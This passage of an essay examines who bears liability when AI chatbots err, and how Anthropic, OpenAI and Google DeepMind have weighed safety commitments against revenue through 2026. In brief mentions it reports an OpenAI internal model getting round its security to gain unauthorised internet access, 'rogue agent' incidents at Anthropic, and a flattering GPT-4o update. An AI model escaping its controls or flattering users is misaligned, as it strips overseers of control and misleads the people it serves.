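The shop can't easily recover this from Anthropic, which never promised accurate answers and made the shop responsible for checking them. Even if an arbitrator found Anthropic at fault, a shop that spent $2,000 a month on tokens could recover at most $24,000. If the shop used OpenAI and one of the 400 customers sued the lab, OpenAI's agreement would require the shop to cover the lab's legal costs and any damages, because the claim would concern the shop's own application.

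Many shops buy their agent from a company such as Intercom, which adds another contract. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolved conversation. A customer who has been promised $150 will probably leave satisfied, and the conversation would then count as resolved. If all 400 false promises were counted this way, Intercom would earn $396 from them.

There is a good argument for leaving this loss with the shop. The shop knows its own refund policy and can use an ordinary program to reject any refund the policy doesn't allow, while Anthropic can't know the policies of every shop that uses Claude. The argument is much weaker if the mistake came from a fault in Anthropic's servers, like those of August 2025, because the shop could neither prevent nor see such a fault.

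### What courts have decided

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided an early case on chatbot promises, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow claims after travel.

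Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a passenger should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. It concerned only the airline and its passenger, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a technology supplier should share the loss. But the tribunal applied ordinary law on careless statements, which makes the furniture shop's position look weak. The notice Anthropic requires, saying that the agent can make mistakes, may help the shop a little. However, a shop that sends customers to an agent to ask about refunds will struggle to argue that they shouldn't have believed its answers.

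Warnings helped OpenAI more in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors, quickly found the claim was untrue and never published it. The two cases are compatible because Moffatt reasonably believed the chatbot and lost money, whereas the journalist did not believe ChatGPT and Walters could show no loss.

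The most serious US lawsuits concern users who died. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app, and Google, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also let the mother argue that Google was liable as the supplier of a component, reasoning that could apply to a lab whose model runs inside another company's app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a final ruling on these points.

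The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November. No jury had decided a case of this kind by the start of 2026. The outcomes will depend heavily on whether courts treat a chatbot's conversation as speech or as the behaviour of a badly designed product.

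A contract also doesn't protect a lab from claims by people who never signed it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police officials said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a murder investigation in July 2026. A liability cap of 12 months' fees would not bind someone whom the police wrongly investigated after such a tip.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

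The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Companies can't remove this liability by contract.

The directive would not help with the false refunds. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim for their own harm, so a business whose accounts are wrong has to rely on its contract. A patient who takes a dangerous dose because of a health app's advice would have a much better case.

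Under the older rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence would be useful to a lab, which keeps changing the software around its model. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that is still under the manufacturer's control. Suppose a health app gives safe advice in January, the lab changes its serving software in March, and the app then recommends a dangerous dose. The app's maker could be liable even though it changed nothing, and so could the lab, as the maker of a defective component.

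If a customer substantially modifies a product and the original manufacturer doesn't control the change, the customer becomes a manufacturer itself. Fine-tuning a general model to give medical advice might count, though courts will have to decide how much change is substantial. A substantial modification also restarts the period for bringing claims, which normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market.

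Injured people will also find it easier to get evidence. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and presume that the product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. This second presumption is important for language models because their faults are hard to trace.

### Insurance and what investors are told

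Businesses can't count on their existing insurance to cover these losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to add them, so a business has to read its own policy. The furniture shop's general policy might never have covered false refunds anyway, because such policies mainly cover injuries and property damage.

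Some insurers sell separate cover. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies that cover losses when a model performs worse than expected. The policies are sold through Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems. If the shop's agent was right 95% of the time when the policy began and 85% later, the policy might pay for losses from the additional errors but not from the original 5%. The shop would need good tests to measure either figure.

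Insurers are wary of covering losses from AI output because many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $1 million in an average year and will pay more than $1.8 million less than once in a hundred years. If all the shops rely on one model and fail together, the average is still $1 million a year, but the insurer will owe $100 million about once in a hundred years.

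Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 filing that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). ABC News reports that Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got round them. A company has good reason to disclose such risks, because shareholders can sue under securities law if it hides them. But the same statements could help an injured person argue that the company knew its safeguards might fail.

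### Whether liability would make sales safer

Supporters of stronger liability argue that it would make labs count harm to other people as a cost when deciding how long to test a model. Suppose a one-month delay costs a lab $450 million and removes a 5% chance of a failure that would injure people and cause $10 billion in damages. If the lab would have to pay all the damages, the delay saves it an average of $500 million in damages, which is more than the delay costs. If contracts and legal uncertainty reduce the lab's share to a tenth, the delay saves it only $50 million in damages, and the lab has a financial reason to release the model without the delay.

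Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A lab with $150 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $150 billion one, and Anthropic's warning about insurance suggests that insurers would not cover the rest. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become uninsurable disasters, so that labs pay for the risk before such a disaster happens. That would strengthen the incentive, but courts would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not occur, which Anthropic and its outside evaluators already find very hard.

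Opponents worry that labs would disclose less. OpenAI's admission that it launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' concerns was useful to other developers, but it would also be useful to a lawyer suing the company. A cautious legal department might tell staff not to publish similar accounts, or not to run tests whose results could look bad in court. Disclosure rules reduce the first danger, because courts can demand internal documents whether or not the lab has published them. They do much less to stop labs from avoiding tests, because there would be no results to hand over. Laws that require testing, or a legal defence for companies that test well, would help more.

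The effect of liability on smaller sellers depends on who has to pay. A startup that sells a health app can't pay a large judgment as easily as Google can, and may be unable to buy insurance. If the law made every seller in the chain strictly liable, some small companies would leave the market. But current contracts already put most of the risk on small sellers, who promise their customers a working product while the lab limits what it owes the sellers. Making labs liable for faults in their own models and servers would relieve small sellers of costs they can't control. The shop should still pay for its agent's invented refunds, because it could have prevented them with a simple check.

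## What happens to safety commitments when they cost money

Stronger liability might push labs to spend more on safety. For now, the people who control each lab mostly decide for themselves how much money to give up for safety. Their past decisions are the best guide to what they will do next, although more than one motive could explain most of those decisions.

### Who can overrule a commercial decision

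Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh the company's public purpose against its stockholders' returns, which allows them to put safety first but rarely forces them to. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, according to Parekh, so about 24,000 shares would be enough. Someone harmed by a Claude model could not sue under this duty unless they also owned shares. Judges also tend to accept an informed decision by directors who had no personal interest in it.

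The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. According to Anthropic's November 17 share filing, the trust's Class T shares let the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, but give them no share of the profits and no vote on most other matters. The trustees can replace directors who neglect safety, though they normally can't cancel a release themselves. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until April 2026, more than two and a half years after Anthropic announced the arrangement.

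Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, through a single Class F share held by a company they own. Outside investors therefore can't outvote them to make Anthropic test less or release sooner. They can sell their shares, which would hurt employees who hold stock.

Stockholders may also be able to override the trust. When Anthropic introduced it in 2023, the company described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the founders' votes count toward that supermajority, nobody can override the trust without them. The founders would need only a third of the remaining votes if the threshold were two thirds, or 70% of the remaining votes if it were 85%. The trust is thus well protected against outside investors but less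 so against the founders, who run the company it is meant to check.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind put the final say in other hands:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The OpenAI Foundation | Alphabet's stockholders, with about half the votes held by Google's two founders |
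| Directors' duty on safety | Balance it against returns | Consider only the mission | No special duty |
| Who above the lab's managers can stop a release | The board | The board and the foundation's safety committee | Alphabet's management and board |

OpenAI has the strictest rules on paper. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so most of the people checking the company were also running it. The foundation's 26% stake also gives it a financial interest in the company's success.

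DeepMind has no comparable outside check. Its leaders can argue for caution, but Alphabet can overrule them, and Alphabet's directors have no public purpose to weigh against profit.

Formal powers may also fail when people try to use them, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Altman in 2023. Anthropic's trustees could face the same trouble if they replaced directors over a delayed model and the staff sided with management.

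### The promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

Version 2, from October 2024, kept the promise but added an exception. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge how large the overall risk was and press the US government to act. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed one of its security standards, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders.

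Anthropic dropped its promise to stop unilaterally in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. It wrote in the new policy that if careful companies stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Under an appendix, whether Anthropic must delay now depends on what its competitors are doing.

Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, but its safeguards aren't ready. The company's 2023 policy would have required a pause, whatever other companies did. Under version 3 of the policy, if OpenAI already sold a similar model with weak safeguards, Anthropic could go ahead after explaining its reasoning and getting approval from its board and the trust.

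Anthropic can't easily estimate what the old promise would have cost, because nobody knows how long a pause would have lasted. When it announced version 3, the company cited a finding by the research institute RAND that the highest level of security for model weights was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A lab that had promised to wait for that level might have paused long enough to miss several generations of models.

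Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that rigid promises can tie a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and take people and money away from better ones. He accepted that flexible policies can let a company rationalize what it already wants to do. But he thought the harm from rigidity was just as real, especially in a field that changes so fast.

Critics called the revision a broken promise. A commitment to stop is useful mainly when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one before having to act on it. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that the change was further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

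The charge is fair with regard to people who joined or supported Anthropic because of the pledge. The company had always reserved the right to amend its policy, but had presented the pause as the policy's main purpose. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to update the required safeguards, but a weaker reason to drop the principle that a lab without adequate safeguards should wait.

The decision shows that Anthropic was unwilling to commit in advance to falling behind competitors. It reveals little about motive, because a company that sincerely thought pausing alone would make the world less safe would have made the same change as one that wanted to protect its sales.

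### Competitor clauses elsewhere

OpenAI had written a similar exception into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

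The last condition could allow a large cut in safeguards. If OpenAI normally required safeguards that stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the competitor's stopped 60%, safeguards that stopped 61% would satisfy it. The rule against adding meaningfully to the risk might prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI would make that judgement itself. Google DeepMind also wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

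Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, because a safeguard achieves less if attackers can use another model. But together the clauses let the least careful lab lower the standard for everyone. They would work better with a minimum standard for all labs, which only a government or a binding agreement between the labs could set.

### The Pentagon's terms

In 2026 Anthropic rejected the US Department of Defense's demand to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. The department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and was powerful enough to punish it for refusing.

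Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline in late February and threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Amodei still refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth carried out his threat. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day.

Losing the contract was a small part of the cost. Even if it had brought in $100 million a year, that would have been only about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The label was a bigger threat because it could scare off military contractors and other businesses. In March, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. He had a legal reason to stress the damage, and revenue kept growing fast in the months that followed, but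 Anthropic could not have known in February that it would.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

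The government objected more broadly that elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a tool. Anthropic answered that it may choose what it sells. Both positions have merit, but a supplier's right to refuse a sale does not settle whether the government may then discourage other customers from buying from that supplier.

Of all the cases, this is the best evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue for a principle, because Hegseth had named the penalty before Amodei answered. But the principle was narrow. Anthropic had sought military business and wanted to keep it, and Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models weren't reliable enough, without ruling them out permanently. Giving in could also have driven away employees, many of whom joined because of the company's reputation. Refusing two uses of a model also doesn't prevent a lab from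 racing to build the next one.

### Customers with Chinese owners

Anthropic gave up another group of customers in September 2025. It already refused to sell in China, but Chinese companies could still buy Claude through subsidiaries abroad. The new rule excluded any business, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries where Anthropic does not sell. For example, a Singapore software firm 60% owned by a Chinese company would lose access.

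An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Amodei later put the figure at several hundred million. At $300 million a year, the loss would equal about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue and exceed the loss from the Pentagon contract alone.

Anthropic gave security reasons for cutting off Chinese-owned firms, including that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with the state. But the rule also helped it commercially. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The rule makes that harder, so a company that cared only about its lead might have adopted it too.

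Anthropic was more flexible about investors than about customers. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei explained why the company would seek money from Gulf states even though this was likely to enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, the same month Anthropic banned Chinese-owned customers. The two decisions aren't contradictory, because a customer can misuse a model in ways that an investor with no access to it cannot. But Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake when it relaxed its objections to Gulf investors, compared with the hundreds of millions it lost by banning Chinese-owned customers.

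### The pauses of November 30, 2026

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced several delays in Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. News reports often treated them as one delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with a pause on releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) led with a delay in training. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applied the six weeks to the release, although in the essay they refer to training.

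| Measure | What it covers | Duration | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, with no date given | Sales of existing models |
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller-scale research |
| Internal limit | Full internal use of one frontier model | While Anthropic tested it and strengthened its controls | Limited internal use |
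| Waiting period | Using each new model that advances the frontier to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Other uses of the model |

The pause covers only general release, so as worded it would still let Anthropic offer a new model to vetted organisations, as it did with Mythos Preview. Amodei wrote that the company's classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, and that the pause had delayed some launches, though he didn't name the models.

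Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research during the training delay, and Amodei expects this work to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei mainly wanted to use the delay to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. The delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

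In recent months, Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that build and run its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

#### What the delays might cost

Amodei gave no dollar figure. He described six weeks as a very substantial delay because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If releasing the next generation of models six weeks late lost Anthropic a tenth of what its newest models earn, the delay would cost about $620 million at the third quarter's pace, or under 4% of that quarter's revenue. The cost could be much higher if a competitor released a clearly better model in those weeks.

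Customers had probably noticed little by the end of November. Anthropic had released one new version of Fable after 84 days and the next after 69. At that pace, the successor to Fable 5.2 would come out between mid-January and early February. A release pause that ended by then would hardly delay Fable, though it might still delay other models.

The staff moves may set a lab back more than they seem to. If 100 engineers were each paid $1 million a year, an invented figure, their combined annual pay would equal about half a day of Anthropic's revenue. The larger loss is the work they would have done on new models, since experienced people are scarce. A lab can also restart a training run in January more easily than it can rebuild a team.

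#### Investors and rivals

The announcement did not alarm investors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day and closed at $106.45, Ortutay reports. They had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, so the rise added about $260 billion to its value.

That rise is hundreds of times the estimated cost of the delay, but the delay can't be its only cause. Nolan notes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which could also have attracted buyers. Investors may also have concluded that a company willing to wait was confident of its lead. The price rise shows only that the announcement did not frighten them, so fear of their reaction would be a poor excuse for refusing similar delays in future.

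OpenAI responded within hours. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round its security and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks that summer after two incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Unlike those earlier delays, the November one was not prompted by an incident, according to Amodei.

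Altman had supported slowing down since September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected it to have a cost but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly. He also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI largely did so in November. This gives some support to Amodei's "Race to the Top". But admitting evaluators costs much less than delaying a model, and OpenAI's training delay followed a security failure, so Anthropic's example may have had little to do with that delay.

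Competition law complicates any joint slowdown, because companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver so that labs can coordinate, but that the labs have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

#### Critics of the delay

Some critics thought the delay was too short to matter. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated its effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he concluded that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspected this was slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the six weeks and produces most of the progress that would have occurred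 without the delay.

Lifland expects the waiting period to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule as AI took over more of the research, he estimates it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the waiting period could matter much more than the measure that got more attention.

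Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious about a joint slowdown. Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. If a year or two of careful work is enough, a modest slowdown within America's lead over China might be enough. Lifland thinks it will take many years, which is longer than any lead America has.

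Others doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post by StanislavKrym (2026), asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would probably produce a whistleblower. The embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture might also be able to check whether the pause was real. A report from them on how the company used its chips before and during the delay would be much better evidence than the essay.

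Many ordinary users were annoyed. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) takes its headline from someone who replied to Amodei's post that they hoped Google would crush the company. Others who replied accused both labs of using safety to get government protection from competitors.

The timing can also support a suspicious reading. In September the political communication scholar David Karpf had argued that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests could not be aligned. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observed that Amodei was worried about the pace of AI, but not enough to delay the company's share offering. Anthropic did announce its pause only after it had the money, but if it had done so a week before the offering, critics could have called the announcement an advertisement.

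The November decisions are in tension with Anthropic's argument in February that holding back alone made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. It has now delayed a training run without requiring its competitors to do the same. Perhaps the company's leaders became more worried over the summer, as Amodei says, or a larger lead meant they had less to lose by waiting. A short delay that Anthropic can end when it likes is also much easier to accept than the open-ended promise it dropped.

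### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning about the danger, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. They also wrote that it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that would benefit it.

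*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, says the Center, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, led the effort. The press release the Center issued on the day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), said it had joined the coalition. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

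The signatories disagree about AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points to Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who also signed, runs an institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Wolf and Verdon may object to Anthropic's support for regulation, while Soares thinks the company is far too reckless. Some signatories also run companies that could gain if Anthropic's reputation suffered. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence for any one of the charges.

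Other protests that month had different organisers and demands. Nolan reports that on the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to call for a ban on self-improving AI. The statement urged people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but did not demand a ban. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for every lab to pause for six months, was also separate, although the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, signed both the letter and the statement.

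The charge of weakening pledges is correct, but this was only partly done quietly. Anthropic announced the February revision on its website and discussed it with a journalist. But it used an amendment to a share filing, where few people outside finance would look, to disclose that it had met its AI research threshold.

The lobbying charge has some support as well. In October someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had written. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and was unsure it would be better than no law, because it would override so many state laws. In his November essay, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. Either the company had changed its position or the draft had never fully reflected it.

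Amodei addressed the wider criticism in the same essay, twelve days after the statement. He defended the "Race to the Top" by claiming that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission. Nolan presents his proposed 14-day waiting period as partly an answer to such concerns. The wait answers the complaint about speed in principle, but it is a small concession to people who want no race at all.

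On the claim about revenue, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real cost and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances dictated its choice in ways outsiders can't easily see. The record supports this mixed assessment. He also considers the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards badly inadequate. That judgment depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is, so a list of forgone sales can't settle it.

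### Whether safety attracts customers

Anthropic hopes it will not have to choose between safety and sales. In September, before the delays, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company wanted to succeed commercially while building carefully, and to get labs to compete on safety. Its share filing also presents the company to investors as committed to safety, starting on the cover. These statements come from the seller, so they explain Anthropic's strategy but do not show why anyone bought Claude.

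Buyers can use "safety" to mean protection for themselves or protection for the public. A bank benefits directly from a model that keeps its data private, follows instructions and resists attacks hidden in emails, and may well pay for these qualities. A filter that stops strangers from designing a biological weapon mostly benefits people who will never be Anthropic's customers. The bank's managers may be glad the filter exists, but they get the same protection whether they buy Claude or leave it to others to support the company.

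The evidence on the first kind of safety is encouraging for Anthropic, though indirect. The company has sold very successfully to businesses, which have more to lose from unreliable software than most consumers do. But it also had some of the best coding models, and its sales figures don't show how much each factor contributed. Its growth slowed when OpenAI released a stronger model, although its reputation for safety had not obviously changed.

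Customers have often resisted measures against catastrophic misuse. Biologists complained about blocked requests, and businesses objected so strongly to 30 days of data storage that Anthropic waived it for some. Before Anthropic's listing, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promise to slow down worried buyers too. A startup that has planned its product around next year's model has reason to dislike a delay, even if its founders share Amodei's fears.

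The Pentagon dispute is the clearest sign that standing by a principle can win customers. In the days after Anthropic refused the department's terms, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and many people announced they were leaving ChatGPT. But those users were reacting to a public dispute over surveillance and weapons, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. During the same weeks, the company told a court that the dispute had made some business customers hesitate.

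A better test would compare similar buyers choosing between two models of equal price and quality, one with a stronger safety record. A lab could also ask departing customers why they left, though people may weigh safety more heavily when answering a survey than when buying. If a stronger safety record persuaded 2% more of the buyers in the comparison to choose Claude, the extra revenue might pay for better classifiers, but it would not come close to covering the cost of a long pause.

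If safety turned out to be very profitable, Anthropic's spending on it would be weaker evidence of principle, because a company that cared only about money would spend the same. The spending would also be more likely to last. Employees and investors can accept a cost for a while if they believe in the founders, but they have less reason to object to something that pays for itself. Measures that protect outsiders and bring in no customers most need legal backing, and Amodei now asks for a law to provide it.
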